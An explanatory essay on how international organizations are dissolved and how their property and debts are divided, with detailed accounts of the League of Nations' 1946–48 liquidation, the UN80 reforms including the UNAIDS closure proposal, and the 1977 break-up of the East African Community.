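# Dissolving international organizations and dividing what they own, from the League of Nations to a future AI consortium

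## How an international organization ends in law

An international organization is a body that states create by treaty and that has a legal existence separate from theirs. Examples include the United Nations, the World Health Organization (WHO) and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory outside Geneva. The founding treaty sets the organization's powers and membership. Some treaties also set out how the organization will end, but many, including the UN Charter, do not.

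When an international organization closes, someone has to take over its buildings, money, equipment and files, and someone has to pay its debts. Since 1946, states have dealt with this in cases as different as the League of Nations' orderly handover to the UN and the insolvency of the International Tin Council. They would face it again if they created and later dissolved a joint organization to develop advanced artificial intelligence. Several proposals for such an organization have been published. Its most valuable property would probably be trained AI models and the computers that run them.

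An organization can own things only if it exists in law separately from its members. The International Court of Justice advised in 1949 that the UN could claim compensation in its own name for the killing of its mediator in Palestine, Folke Bernadotte, because its members had given it tasks that it could not carry out without legal personality. Under a 1946 convention on the UN's privileges and immunities, states also recognize its capacity in national law to sign contracts, buy and sell property and go to court. So the UN, rather than its members, owns the buildings it buys and owes the bills it runs up. Whether members must pay if an organization cannot is a harder question, which reached the English courts after the International Tin Council ran out of money in 1985.

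Dissolution is the legal end of an international organization. Liquidation is the work of closing it by collecting what it is owed, paying its debts, and handing over or selling what remains. Succession is the transfer of its functions to another body, with or without its property. Any of these can happen without the others. The Western European Union, a defence organization, transferred its social and cultural work in 1960 and in 2000 agreed to give up its crisis-management work, but it existed until 30 June 2011.

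Changing an organization's name or charter does not dissolve it. The Organization for European Economic Co-operation became the OECD in 1961, and the OECD's convention provides that the two are the same legal person. In such a case the organization keeps its property, because the owner has not changed.

### Ways of ending

An organization can end by a unanimous decision of its own organs, by the consent of its member states, or by disuse (Schmalenbach 2017, *International Organizations or Institutions, Succession*, in the Max Planck encyclopedia of public international law). A founding treaty can also fix the end in advance, through a date or a triggering event. The treaty of the European Coal and Steel Community had a term of fifty years and expired in 2002.

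Members usually consent to dissolution in a new agreement. The East African Common Services Organization, for instance, ceased to exist in 1967 under the Kampala Treaty (Amerasinghe 2009, *Dissolution and succession*). The clearest cases of dissolution by an organ's decision come from the end of the Soviet bloc, when two organizations ended without successors. Ministers of Comecon, the bloc's economic organization, voted to dissolve it on 26 June 1991, and the Warsaw Pact's political committee disbanded the military alliance in Prague five days later (Klabbers 2009, *Dissolution and succession*).

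An organ may vote to close its own organization without having the power to do so. Schmalenbach treats several such votes as statements of what the member states themselves wanted. One is the 1947 decision to end the UN Relief and Rehabilitation Administration (UNRRA), which had run postwar aid. If every member goes along with the closure after such a vote, their tacit approval makes up for the missing power.

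An organization can end through disuse, without any decision to dissolve it. The Conference of Independent African States faded away after African governments founded the Organization of African Unity in 1963. Disuse is probably the most awkward ending when there is property to divide, because no one has named a liquidator, set a date for valuing the assets or told creditors where to send their claims.

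### Forms of succession

Functions can pass to another body in five ways, and Schmalenbach gives examples of each:

- Replacement: a new organization takes over the work of a dissolved one. The African Union replaced the Organization of African Unity in 2002.
- Transfer of single functions: the old organization survives with less to do, as the Western European Union did after 1960.
- Merger: two organizations end and a new one begins. In 1975 the European Space Agency took over all the rights and obligations of two earlier bodies, one for space research and one for launchers.
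- Absorption: one organization disappears into another that keeps its identity. The International Bureau of Education became part of UNESCO in 1969.
- Separation: an organ leaves its parent and becomes an organization itself. The UN Industrial Development Organization left the UN in this way in 1985.

An organization's work can also pass to several others. UNRRA's functions went to the International Refugee Organization, the WHO, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and UNICEF.

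Nearly all of this depends on consent, and where the old and new memberships differ, both sets of members must consent. When the FAO replaced the International Institute of Agriculture in Rome, all the institute's members ratified a special protocol, and the FAO's constitution required its own members' agreement too. The one known exception arose after South Africa refused to place South West Africa, now Namibia, under UN trusteeship. The International Court of Justice held that the League's power to supervise the territory had passed to the UN by operation of law. Schmalenbach draws two conditions from the Court's opinions: the dissolved organization must have performed an essential function in a regime that binds all states, and a similar organization must be willing to take on that function. No similar case has followed, and she finds no customary rule in this one. The case concerned a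 supervisory power and transferred no assets.

### Property does not follow the function

Schmalenbach's central legal point is that a body that takes over an organization's functions does not acquire title to its property unless the parties separately agree to that. Property often does move with the functions, especially when the two memberships largely overlap, but she describes such transfers as "a matter of convenience and utility". For example, the title of the 1968 UNESCO agreement refers to the transfer of "the assets and functions" of the education bureau, which had to be granted separately.

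The same separation applies to everything else an organization leaves behind. Employment contracts end with the employer, and the successor need not hire anyone. Agreements with outside states, such as the state where the organization has its premises (the host state), do not pass to the successor automatically. Debts stay with the old organization unless the new one agrees to assume them. In *Wencak v United Nations*, a New York court ruled in 1956 that the UN had not taken on UNRRA's liabilities by agreeing to administer its liquidation, even though the UN had received UNRRA's assets. This is hard on creditors, because a solvent organization may receive the property while the debt stays with one that has no assets left.

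States sometimes prefer a loose link between an old organization and its successor. Dijkstra, Debre and Heinkelmann-Wild (2023) note in *Governance abhors a vacuum* that a change of membership raises questions about assets and liabilities, so founders may find it easier to create a new organization with no legal tie to the old one. The FAO's constitution does not mention the agricultural institute whose work the FAO took over.

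No general treaty fills the gap. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts codifications of international law, listed succession between organizations as a possible topic in 1996 but had not taken it up when Schmalenbach wrote. She attributes this to states settling almost every case with its own detailed agreement, which leaves little need for a general code. Such agreements work well as long as the members are still willing to negotiate.

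The law of state succession is a poor substitute, even though states also break up and leave property and debts. It covers cases where one state replaces another in governing a piece of land, and it is meant to prevent a legal vacuum there. An organization governs no land, and its successor takes over a task instead.

The rules for states are weak even when applied to states. Diplomats adopted a convention on state property, archives and debts in Vienna in 1983, by 54 votes to 11 with 11 abstentions. It needs fifteen states to enter into force and still has not done so. It had seven by August 2009, when the former British diplomat Anthony Aust described its defects in *Vienna Convention on Succession of States in Respect of State Property*. The convention relies heavily on equity to divide movable property, which Aust considers too vague a basis for dividing any particular item. Yugoslavia's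 successor states settled in 2001 through what he calls "old-fashioned horse-trading", in an agreement with fifty pages of annexes and no reference to the convention. The Czechs and Slovaks settled more easily, dividing most things roughly two to one in line with their populations, a solution that Aust does trace to the convention's equitable principles. An organization has no population on which to base such a division.

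### The pro rata rule

What organizations have instead is a record of who paid. Schmalenbach states the rule for liquidation this way: every member has a right to a share of the assets, after debts, in proportion to its total contributions. As a formula:

member's share = (assets − debts) × (that member's contributions ÷ all members' contributions)

Suppose an organization with three members closes with assets worth $500 million and debts of $140 million, leaving $360 million to divide. State A has paid in $600 million, B $360 million and C $240 million, for a total of $1,200 million. A contributed half of the total, so it receives $180 million. B contributed 30% and receives $108 million, and C contributed 20% and receives $72 million.

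The formula works only if every asset has a price. Suppose the assets include a headquarters in C worth $150 million, which C wants to keep. C's share is only $72 million, so it must pay A and B a combined $78 million. If C refuses, A and B have a claim against it, but the building is on C's territory. If the parties cannot agree on what the headquarters is worth, the formula cannot be applied until someone with authority sets a value. The formula also does not settle which contributions count, whether a state that left ten years ago gets anything, or what happens when debts exceed assets.

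### Two written closure clauses

Some founding treaties answer these questions in advance, as Article XIV of CERN's 1953 convention does. The organization must dissolve if its membership falls below five states, and the members may agree to dissolve it at any time. Unless they agree otherwise when it dissolves, the state where CERN has its seat, Switzerland, carries out the liquidation, although most of the laboratory's largest ring lies under France. Any surplus goes to the states that are members on the day of dissolution, in proportion to what each has paid since joining. A state that withdrew earlier gets no share, regardless of how much it paid.

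The same states bear any deficit, but in proportion to their assessed contributions for the current year. In the example above, state A paid half of all contributions over the organization's life. If its economy has shrunk and its current assessment is 40%, it would receive half of a surplus but bear only 40% of a deficit.

The International Bank for Reconstruction and Development, the original lending arm of the World Bank, has a much longer clause in Article VI of its Articles of Agreement. A majority of its governors, holding a majority of the votes, can permanently stop its lending. After that, the bank may only preserve its assets, turn them into cash and settle its obligations. It pays creditors first, using its assets and, if those fall short, calling in the capital that members have promised but not paid. Members stay liable for that unpaid capital until the bank has discharged every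 claim, including guarantees that may never fall due.

The governors may vote to distribute assets to members only after the bank has paid or provided for all creditors, and each member must settle what it owes the bank before receiving its share. The bank divides the assets in proportion to members' shareholdings, whereas CERN divides them in proportion to members' contributions.

The two clauses differ mostly because the organizations raise money differently. The bank borrows from investors, who would charge more or refuse to lend if members could take the bank's assets before creditors were repaid. CERN is funded mainly by annual contributions from governments, and its drafters worried more about fairness among those governments. Both clauses deal with money and don't assign any particular machine, archive or invention to anyone, so under either treaty the members would still have to negotiate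 over anything they wanted for its own sake.

### How common endings are

Many international organizations have ceased to exist, although scholars long assumed that they almost never did. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, tested that assumption by tracing every organization founded between 1815 and 2005, and found that 218 of 561, or 39%, had ceased to exist by 2015. The Correlates of War dataset, another widely used source, has 200 terminations among 534 organizations, as Dijkstra and colleagues report. Dijkstra and Debre (2022), in *The Death of Major International Organizations*, started from the same 534, checked cases against primary and secondary sources, recoded some, and counted 140 deaths, or 26%.

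These figures differ partly because researchers define an organization's death differently. Correlates of War codes an organization as dead if it has fewer than three member states, has reported no plenary meeting for ten years or has no working secretariat, so its count includes bodies that nobody formally closed. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni sorts endings into expiry, dissolution, succession, merger or absorption, and disuse. The two datasets differ on whether a successor existed in about a fifth of terminated cases. For example, one lists the International Office of Public Hygiene, whose duties passed to the WHO under a 1946 protocol, as dead, while the other lists it as replaced. Roughly sixty organizations founded since 1900 took over their mandate, members and core functions directly from a predecessor, though the count depends on how strictly "directly" is defined.

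Dijkstra and Debre call an organization major if it had a large membership, a high degree of institutionalization or a substantial staff. They identify twenty-one major organizations that died, a death rate of 10%, compared with 33% among minor ones. The headline rates therefore mostly reflect small bodies, some of which probably had little to divide beyond office furniture and a bank account.

For the question of property, what happens after organizations end is more useful to know than how often they end. Dijkstra and colleagues traced what continued, in legal form and in assets, after 26 major organizations ended. Other institutions fully replaced nine of them, took over parts of another twelve, and carried on nothing from the remaining five. Partial replacement was the most common outcome, and it is the one in which somebody has to decide item by item what goes where. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni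 finds that technical and scientific organizations die less often than others, frequently in peacetime, and tend to have successors. Security organizations die more often, usually amid geopolitical upheaval, and tend to have none. A security organization is therefore more likely to close when its members are least able to agree on a successor.

### Closures and mergers at the UN since 2025

Her dataset leaves out bodies created by other organizations, because states join them without a separate treaty. Such bodies are the main targets of UN80, the cost-cutting reform programme the UN began in 2025, its eightieth year.

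The General Assembly has approved one merger, which will combine two training bodies, the UN Institute for Training and Research and the UN System Staff College, into an institute called UNICLI that starts on 1 January 2027. Some member states objected, according to Global Bar Magazine's *FN-reformen* (2026). The new institute will have 153 staff, 26% fewer than its predecessors. Arete News' *U.N. training merger to cut staffing by 26% under UN80 reforms* (2026) puts the expected savings at $5.5 million to $7 million and the one-time transition cost at $7 million to $9 million. In September 2026, women's organizations were still resisting a proposal to merge the UN Population Fund with UN Women, as Cullinan reported in *Controversy Over Merger Of UN Women And UNFPA Continues* (2026).

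The proposal to close UNAIDS came closest to an actual dissolution. The UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) set up this joint programme on HIV in 1994, and eleven organizations now sponsor it. By late 2025 its managers were already cutting the secretariat by more than half and its presence from 84 countries to 54, according to DevelopmentAid's *UNAIDS’ future in doubt as UN and agency diverge on closure plans*. UNAIDS's *Terms Of Reference PCB Working Group on the further transition and integration* (2026) records that six of the sponsors, including the WHO and UNICEF, became lead agencies and the other five became affiliates.

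The UN Secretary-General wanted to go further and "sunset" UNAIDS by the end of 2026, moving its expertise into other UN bodies. He could only propose this, as the bureau of the programme's board pointed out in a statement published in September 2025, which called the UN80 proposals non-binding (UNAIDS, 2025). Under the official timetable in the United Nations' *UN80 Initiative Progress and Next Steps* (2026), the plan would go to the board by October and to ECOSOC for a decision in November. The specialized agencies that co-sponsor the programme would decide separately on their own participation.

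On 26 October 2026 the UNAIDS board rejected the closure and chose a smaller secretariat, or "hub", Cullinan (2026) reported the next day in *UNAIDS Board Rejects 'Sunsetting', Opting Instead For Transformation*. The board's chair was to take the decision to ECOSOC. Staff numbers had by then fallen from 608 to 294, with only 19 people left at the large Geneva headquarters, and the secretariat's 2026 budget was $85.1 million. The board asked for a transition team to write a fully costed plan. Cullinan reports no decision on the programme's funds and no decision to move its epidemic data elsewhere. The working group behind the decision wants the hub to keep accountability, data and targets as one of its four core functions.

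The programme's obligation to provide the health insurance it has promised to retired staff would outlast the programme, whatever form it takes. The 2024 accounts included the related assets and liabilities on the balance sheet, but the 2025 accounts moved them to a note. In a June 2026 report, the programme's oversight committee advised putting them back on the balance sheet (UNAIDS, 2026).

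## The League of Nations and the United Nations, 1946–1948

When the League of Nations closed in 1946, it also had commitments to retired staff. It owned a palace in Geneva, a library, an archive and the building that housed the International Labour Organization (ILO), and at the end of 1945 its members owed it more than 32 million Swiss francs. Conditions for a liquidation were unusually good. Most League members had already joined the UN, which was ready to take the property, and delegates at the League's last Assembly accepted that the League was finished. Winding it up still took about eighteen months, and the UN did not decide how to pay for the buildings until December 1948.

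### The Common Plan

In December 1945 the commission preparing for the UN's first session set up a committee of eight states to negotiate with the League: Chile, China, France, Poland, South Africa, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United States had never joined the League, and the League had expelled the Soviet Union in 1939 for invading Finland. The Supervisory Commission, which had shared control of the League's finances during the war, negotiated for the League.

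The two sides had a text by 28 January 1946. Under the UN General Assembly's *Common Plan for the Transfer of League of Nations Assets* (1946), the League would hand over all its material property at a fixed valuation. It would receive a credit for that value and divide it among the states entitled to a share. The UN would record its own members' shares in its books, and the General Assembly would decide later how they could use them. The only firm promise was that the credits would start to become available by 31 December 1948.

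The League kept its cash, its debts and its claims on members that had not paid. The UN would have no say in how the League settled these and no responsibility for them. This was better for creditors than the arrangement for UNRRA, whose assets went to the UN while its liabilities did not. The League still had cash when it came to settle with its creditors, and members would divide the remaining cash only after the League had met its obligations.

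The negotiators were supposed to set a price for the League's buildings that gave the UN neither a profit nor a loss, and they chose what the League had originally paid. The UN General Assembly's *Report of the Committee Set Up by the Preparatory Commission* (1946) gives the reasons. Nobody yet knew what the UN would use the buildings for, so valuing them any other way was extremely difficult. The committee considered waiting, but the League's negotiators wanted a clear settlement so that the League could close soon, and a delay might have drawn the UN into financial dealings with non-member states.

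The UN also got a bargain by paying original cost. Knowles and Laking's *Report of the New Zealand Delegates* (1946) described the terms as extremely favourable to the UN, given prices at the time. The two had represented New Zealand at the League's final Assembly, so they were describing a loss to their own side, though New Zealand also belonged to the UN. Anyone can check original cost against the accounts, which may be why the League and the UN agreed on it within six weeks.

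### Approval and dissolution

The UN General Assembly approved the plan on 12 February 1946 in resolution 24(I), *Transfer of Certain Functions, Activities and Assets of the League of Nations*. The resolution dealt with the League's work separately and much more cautiously. The UN agreed to keep the original texts of treaties and do the related clerical work. It would temporarily continue the League's economic, health and drug-control work while its Economic and Social Council studied what to keep. It would consider political functions only if the parties to the relevant treaty asked, and it reserved the right to refuse any function.

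The UN took over all the League's material property but not all of its duties. The League had sponsored nine international loans and had a role in appointing their trustees. A UN preparatory body recommended that the UN take over this role, but the Soviet and Polish delegates objected and the recommendation never reached the General Assembly, according to Myers's *Liquidation of League of Nations Functions* (1948).

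The League's founding treaty, the Covenant, had no clause on dissolution, so the Assembly that met in Geneva from 8 to 18 April 1946 relied on its general power to deal with any matter within the League's sphere of action. It also took over the powers it needed from the League's Council so that the Council would not have to meet. On the last day it approved the Common Plan and voted to dissolve the League. Myers lists 34 states in favour and ten members absent or not voting. Three of the ten were Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which the Soviet Union had annexed in 1940 and which had no governments free to object.

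From 19 April the League existed only to liquidate itself. Keeping it in existence was useful because a body that no longer existed could not have signed over its buildings, collected arrears or defended a lawsuit.

The Assembly also dissolved the Permanent Court of International Justice in The Hague. Some parties to the court's statute were not League members, and delegates discussed outside the meetings whether the League could close it without them. Knowles and Laking report that the facts, and a general wish "to make a tidy job of the liquidation", outweighed such arguments. All the judges had already resigned, and the new International Court of Justice was at work.

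### What moved, and to whom

Seán Lester, the League's last Secretary-General, and Włodzimierz Moderow, the UN's representative in Geneva, signed a detailed transfer agreement on 19 July 1946. On 1 August officials recorded the transfer in Geneva's land register, and ownership of the movable property passed the same day. The UN General Assembly approved these steps only on 7 December, in resolution 79(I), *Transfer of the Assets of the League of Nations* (1946). By then the UN had owned the property for four months, though the two organizations had not yet fixed its final value. This order was safe because they had already agreed on how to calculate that value.

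| Property | Recipient | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Palais des Nations, with the League's rights over the Ariana site on which it stands | UN | Credit to members, at cost |
| 203,446 square metres of land in and near Geneva, with four villas | UN | Credit to members, at cost |
| Library, furniture, equipment and supplies | UN | Part of the valued transfer; the ILO may use the library |
| Archives of the League and the Permanent Court | UN | Part of the transfer of material assets |
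| Gifts from governments, public bodies and individuals | UN | No charge; the donors' original terms continue |
| The ILO's land and building in Geneva | ILO | Full ownership, kept out of the transfer to the UN |
| Working Capital Fund | ILO | States with shares in the fund keep their rights to repayment |
| Staff and judges' pension funds | ILO, if it agreed | The ILO takes on the duty to pay |
| Cash left after debts and reserved payments | League members | Division by past contributions |

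The ILO had grown up alongside the League and drew on the same budget, but it was to continue, so the League had to separate the ILO's property from its own before it could hand anything to the UN. The Assembly Hall, where the ILO held its conferences, could not be separated because it was part of the Palais. The Common Plan therefore gave the ILO a right to use the hall, with the dates and financial terms to be agreed with the UN as needed. The ILO suggested paying a share of the hall's upkeep equal to the share of the year it used the hall.

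Much of the property came with conditions. The League held the Ariana site under a 1929 agreement with Switzerland and could pass on only those rights that were transferable, so both organizations had to deal with the Swiss authorities. The UN took over obligations concerning underground mains and a building restriction on one plot. It also acquired a right of first refusal over a neighbouring property that Latvia had bought in 1938. It received the gifts, some of high artistic value, on the donors' original terms. Knowles and Laking record the hope that the gifts would stay in the building for which the donors had intended them.

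In The Hague, the Permanent Court had used rooms in the Peace Palace, which belonged to the Carnegie Foundation. The League had borrowed from the foundation to alter the rooms and still owed several instalments. The new court would benefit from the alterations, but the UN had to reach its own agreement with the foundation about the premises.

The League's Assembly also transferred to the UN rights that the League did not yet have. France had put an institute for intellectual co-operation at the League's disposal in 1924, and the League stood to receive certain rights in the institute's assets if the institute closed.

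The League worked rent-free in the building it had previously owned until the liquidation was finished. The July agreement gave it the use of premises, furniture and reasonable quantities of supplies for that period.

### Who paid for the Palais

The final valuation was 46,194,569.29 Swiss francs, or $10,809,529.21 at the exchange rate on the day of transfer. The League calculated each member's share under the pro rata rule, based on everything that state had paid since the League began. It then listed credits totaling the full amount for 32 UN members.

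The UN General Assembly decided how states could use the credits on 11 December 1948, twenty days before its deadline. Its resolution 250(III), *Transfer of the assets of the League of Nations* (1948), spread $9,741,994, about nine-tenths of the total, over fifteen yearly instalments, or about $649,000 a year if the instalments were equal. The UN deducted each state's credits from its annual dues, so it never had to pay them out in cash.

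The United Kingdom was entitled to $2,012,725.83. Each time the UN deducted part of this from Britain's dues, it had to make up the difference through the dues of all its members, including Britain, which then paid about 11% of the UN's budget. At that rate, Britain would have contributed about $1.2 million towards the $10.8 million and received $2.0 million, for a net gain of about $0.8 million.

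The United States had never belonged to the League, so it had no credit, and it paid about 40% of the UN's budget. On the same basis, its cost was about $4.3 million. Britain's and the United States' percentages of the budget later fell, so the United States actually paid somewhat less and Britain gained somewhat more. In effect, UN members that had not paid for the Palais des Nations bought shares of it from those that had, and the United States bought by far the largest share.

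The sellers gave generous credit, since the Common Plan provided for no interest on the fifteen equal yearly payments. At an assumed interest rate of 3%, the payments would be worth about four-fifths of their face value when they began. States that shared in the credits therefore made concessions on both the price and the timing of payment.

Only states that were still League members in April 1946 could share in the assets. A proposal to include the Soviet Union because of its part in the war failed at the final Assembly on what Knowles and Laking call technical grounds. The Assembly gave the Soviet Union no money but recorded its recognition of the Soviet contribution to the victory over fascism.

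The Soviet Union raised the matter again at the UN in late 1946, together with Brazil and Chile, both of which had withdrawn from the League. The General Assembly's budget committee argued at length over whether it had the power to deal with the question. According to a New Zealand report in the Papers Past archive, the compromise was that the states with a right to share would consult one another about letting former League members share on a comparable basis. The talks succeeded, and the annex to Resolution 250(III) sets out the adjustments needed to make credits available to nine more states. The Soviet Union received $256,392.68. The word "adjustments" suggests that the original participants gave up part of their own credits.

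The nine states had no right to this money under the League's rule. They got it because they now sat in the General Assembly, which controlled when and how anyone could use the credits. The original participants needed these states' goodwill on many other matters, so they had good reason to compromise.

League members outside the UN needed a different arrangement. Six of them voted for dissolution: Afghanistan, Finland, Ireland, Portugal, Sweden and Switzerland. Afghanistan and Sweden joined the UN later in 1946. The Common Plan left the League to settle the claims of non-members, and the Assembly allowed the liquidators to hold these states' shares of the property in suspense or make some other arrangement with them. Because the credits for UN members equalled the full value of the property, the League probably compensated the others from its cash. If so, they may have done better than Britain,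 which waited until the 1960s for its last deduction.

### Arrears, cash and pensions

The League had to collect what its members owed before it could divide its cash. It had already written off more than 25 million francs of such debt over the years. To encourage payment, it deducted any remaining debt from a state's share of the assets and divided that amount among the other members. For example, a state with a share of 500,000 francs that still owed 200,000 would get 300,000. A state whose debt exceeded its share had less reason to settle, but it remained liable, and the liquidators could accept a smaller sum for prompt payment.

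This worked fairly well. Arrears fell from 29,467,845.28 francs on 31 August 1946 to 11,098,488.61 francs eight months later, when 21 former members still owed money, according to the journal summary *Board of Liquidation* (1947). Some debtors may have settled for less than they owed, so the cash received may have been less than the 18.4 million francs by which arrears fell.

The pensions were harder, since they would be due for decades after the League dissolved. The UN refused to take on either the staff pension fund or the pensions of the Permanent Court's judges. The Assembly turned to the ILO, whose employees already belonged to the staff fund. If the ILO agreed, it would receive the accumulated money and the duty to pay the pensions. The League also added the balances of its reserve fund and of a fund against exchange losses to the staff fund, which gave pensioners a claim on that money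 ahead of member states.

The transfer could have left the ILO with a shortfall that the League had caused. The dissolution resolution, which Knowles and Laking reproduce, guards against this. If paying the League's pensioners produced a deficit, only ILO members that had belonged to the League in April 1946 would cover it, in proportion to their ordinary ILO contributions. Any surplus would go to the ILO. Those members therefore remained liable for the pensions after the League had dissolved, and a permanent organization could collect from them. For long-lasting debts, this is probably the most useful device in the settlement. It depended on finding an organization that would outlive the League, had largely the same members and was willing to take on the task.

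### Why it took eighteen months

The Assembly appointed a nine-member Board of Liquidation to wind up the League. It chose the members mainly for continuity with the League's past financial work, but also considered their personal qualifications, their states' records of paying contributions and a reasonable geographical spread. They came from Bolivia, China, Czechoslovakia, France, India, Norway, South Africa, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Carl Hambro of Norway, who had chaired the wartime Supervisory Commission, chaired the Board.

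The Board could make agreements and give directions in the League's name, and it decided by majority vote, so it did not have to reconvene the member states whenever it met a problem. It had to report to them every three months and consider their comments. The League's auditor stayed in office to check the final accounts.

The Assembly wanted the League dissolved as quickly as possible. Mumby (2022), in *The quiet death of the League of Nations, 1945-48*, finds that the process took much longer than expected and was surprisingly unstructured for an organization known for its bureaucracy. She attributes this to officials having no earlier closure of an intergovernmental organization to learn from, and to their dealing with problems as they arose instead of planning the whole dissolution.

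A shortage of staff slowed the closure further. In her account for the UN library in Geneva, Mumby puts the secretariat at 397 people during the final Assembly, a temporary peak, and at only twenty by the start of 1947. The number fell further over the next six months. Most of the officials had moved to the UN along with their work, often without changing desks. The UN thus kept experienced staff, but the League had very few people left to close its remaining funds, arrange the future of its archives and finish its accounts. Some delays were also beyond the League's control, including one caused by a lawsuit over tax in the United States.

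The Board met for the forty-second and last time on 23 July 1947 and dissolved itself. It closed its accounts as of 31 July. Most of the remaining staff, including Lester, left in August. Three officials stayed to issue the final report, see the audit through and distribute the last of the cash. They finished on 25 October 1947.

Because the American lawsuit was still running, the League appointed Percy Watterson, one of its former treasury officials, as its trustee and liquidating agent, although he already had a new job at the FAO. When the case ended, he wrote to the members, and his letter of January 1948 was the League's last official communication. Appointing one agent with authority to finish a single task cost less than keeping a whole organization open.

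Writers therefore disagree about when the League ended, giving dates from April 1946 to January 1948. The dates that matter for property are 1 August 1946, when the UN became the owner, and October 1947, when the secretariat had no staff left to receive claims.

### The awards the Assembly refused to pay

During the war, the League changed the terms on which it could dismiss staff and then cut their numbers drastically. Several former officials took their cases to its Administrative Tribunal. In *Mayras v. Secretary-General of the League of Nations* (1951), a law report of the tribunal's decision of 26 February 1946, the central issue was whether the Assembly could alter the contracts of serving officials. The tribunal made awards in the officials' favour, but the Assembly declined to honour them at its final session.

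The officials had no other recourse, because the tribunal could not force the Assembly to provide the money. The dissolution resolution also barred the tribunal from hearing new complaints about secretariat employment after 31 October 1946, which left staff whose jobs ended in July three months to bring a case. The tribunal then continued under the ILO, without jurisdiction over those disputes.

In 1953, the UN's Secretary-General asked for $179,420 to cover eleven awards by the UN's own staff tribunal. Some governments thought the General Assembly could refuse. One argument for refusal was that the League had refused to pay similar awards in 1946. The Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for advice.

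The International Court of Justice's *Effect of Awards of Compensation Made by the United Nations Administrative Tribunal* (1954) held, by nine votes to three, that the General Assembly could not refuse to pay the tribunal's awards. The General Assembly had created a real court whose judgments bound the UN, so its awards were debts the UN had already incurred. The power to approve the budget did not allow the General Assembly to refuse such debts. The Court also found that the League's refusal to pay its tribunal's awards in 1946 was not a precedent, because that tribunal had a different statute, the League Assembly acted under a different treaty and the cases had arisen in different circumstances.

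The Court noted that the Assembly "in very special circumstances was winding up the League" and said it did not need to decide whether this justified the League's refusal to pay. That phrase would be a weak basis for another dissolving organization to refuse payment, because most of the Court's reasoning about binding judgments and existing debts would apply just as well to an organization in liquidation. The practical difference is that the UN still had to recruit people who would want to trust its tribunal, while the League would never hire anyone again. Staff of a closing organization are safer if someone sets aside money for pending claims before the members divide what is left.

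### South West Africa

The League's supervision of mandates raised the opposite problem, because nobody had formally transferred it. Mandates were former German and Ottoman territories that other states governed under League oversight. New Zealand administered Western Samoa, and South Africa administered South West Africa, now Namibia.

In its *Resolution on Mandates* (1946), the League of Nations Assembly praised the League's supervision of the mandated territories. As Knowles and Laking summarize the proposal behind the resolution, the League's functions would end with its dissolution, but the UN Charter's new trusteeship system contained corresponding principles. The Assembly took note that the governing states intended to keep administering the territories for the good of their inhabitants until they agreed on other arrangements with the UN. It did not name the UN as supervisor in the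 meantime.

For most territories this caused little trouble. New Zealand declared that the League's end would not reduce its obligations to the Samoans or increase its own rights, and accepted trusteeship. South Africa refused trusteeship for South West Africa and later argued that its duty to answer to an international body had ended with the League.

The International Court advised otherwise in 1950, by twelve votes to two on this point. It reasoned that South Africa's duties towards the inhabitants did not depend on the League's existence and still needed outside supervision. The Charter also protected the existing rights of peoples in mandated territories until new agreements replaced the old ones. The Court concluded that the UN General Assembly had the authority to take over supervision, but could not supervise South Africa more strictly than the League had done.

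Judge Arnold McNair agreed that the mandate survived but found no legal basis for the UN to replace the League as supervisor. South Africa had accepted supervision by one particular body, and he thought the Court was imposing a new obligation by substituting another. This objection is serious, since a state may agree to report to an organization because of who its members are. The majority's answer depends on the inhabitants, who had never been asked about the League's dissolution and would have lost their protection if supervision had lapsed.

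That reasoning does little to support a claim to an organization's property, because no population would lose its rights if a successor did not receive a building or a bank balance. The UN won the argument about succession but did not gain control of the territory. The Court confirmed its view in 1971 and advised that South Africa's presence was by then illegal, but South Africa kept administering Namibia until independence in 1990.

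## The East African Community, 1977–1984

The East African Community stopped working in 1977. Unlike the League, it had no willing recipient for its property, and its three members, Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, did not accept that it was finished. They had fallen out, and each kept whatever Community property was on its own territory. They took seven years to agree on who owed what.

### What the three states owned

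Britain had run many services jointly across its East African territories, and the new states kept running them jointly after independence. Under a 1967 treaty, the Community had four corporations, which ran the railways, the harbours, an airline, and posts and telecommunications. It also ran smaller services, including research institutes.

Much of the equipment was in Kenya. At independence, Nairobi's railway station and workshop were larger than those of the other two countries combined, according to Mwase's *Regional Economic Integration and the Unequal Sharing of Benefits*. The Community's founders tried to spread the headquarters more evenly. Tanzania got the Community's offices and the harbours corporation, Uganda got posts and telecommunications, and Kenya kept the railways and the airline. But most of the telecommunications installations stayed in Nairobi, and Kenya spent the harbours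 corporation's money on expensive equipment for Mombasa alone.

Mwase, an economist in Dar es Salaam, openly criticizes Kenya, but the later valuation supports his general account. He also paraphrases a warning from Tanzania's president, Julius Nyerere, that it was tempting in a quarrel to use "the accidental location of jointly owned East African property" as a bargaining chip.

### How the Community came apart

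The member countries divided the cash first. Each country's branch of a Community corporation was supposed to send its surplus to headquarters. In the crisis that began in 1973, Kenya, which was short of foreign currency, held back money earned on its territory, and Tanzania and Uganda retaliated.

The three states had guaranteed the corporations' World Bank loans jointly and severally, so the Bank could demand the whole debt from any one of them. Memos in the World Bank's *East African Community* archive folder describe late payments from February 1973 onwards. After Uganda's ruler, Idi Amin, claimed part of Kenya in early 1976, neither Kenya nor Tanzania would cover Uganda's share. The Bank suspended disbursements on its loans to Community bodies that April. A month later the three governments agreed on fixed contributions, but only for servicing the debt.

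Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda had no agreed plan for dividing the property when their shared services broke up. The airline's accounts stop on 15 February 1977, and those of the railways and harbours stop on 30 June. Tanzania closed its border with Kenya, and each state set up its own railway, airline, ports and telephone company with the equipment it had.

The original East African Community dissolved in 1977, according to the founding treaty of the present Community (in the copy published by IHRDA, an African human rights institute). The three states did not formally end the 1967 treaty until 1984, and in the meantime each ran jointly owned property as if it were its own.

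### Counting and pricing the property

In January 1978 the three governments chose a Swiss diplomat, Victor Umbricht, as mediator, according to the World Bank's *Announcement of East African Community Countries Name Mediator on January 13, 1978* (1978). He could propose a division but not impose one.

Umbricht first had to find out what assets existed. In February 1980 he told the Bank's president, Robert McNamara, that there had been no records of them. He said the Kenyans had been reluctant to help because they had kept most of the property, so he had obtained information about it elsewhere. By then he believed he knew more than the governments realized. He told McNamara that Kenya had too much, Uganda had far too little, and Tanzania probably had slightly more than it should.

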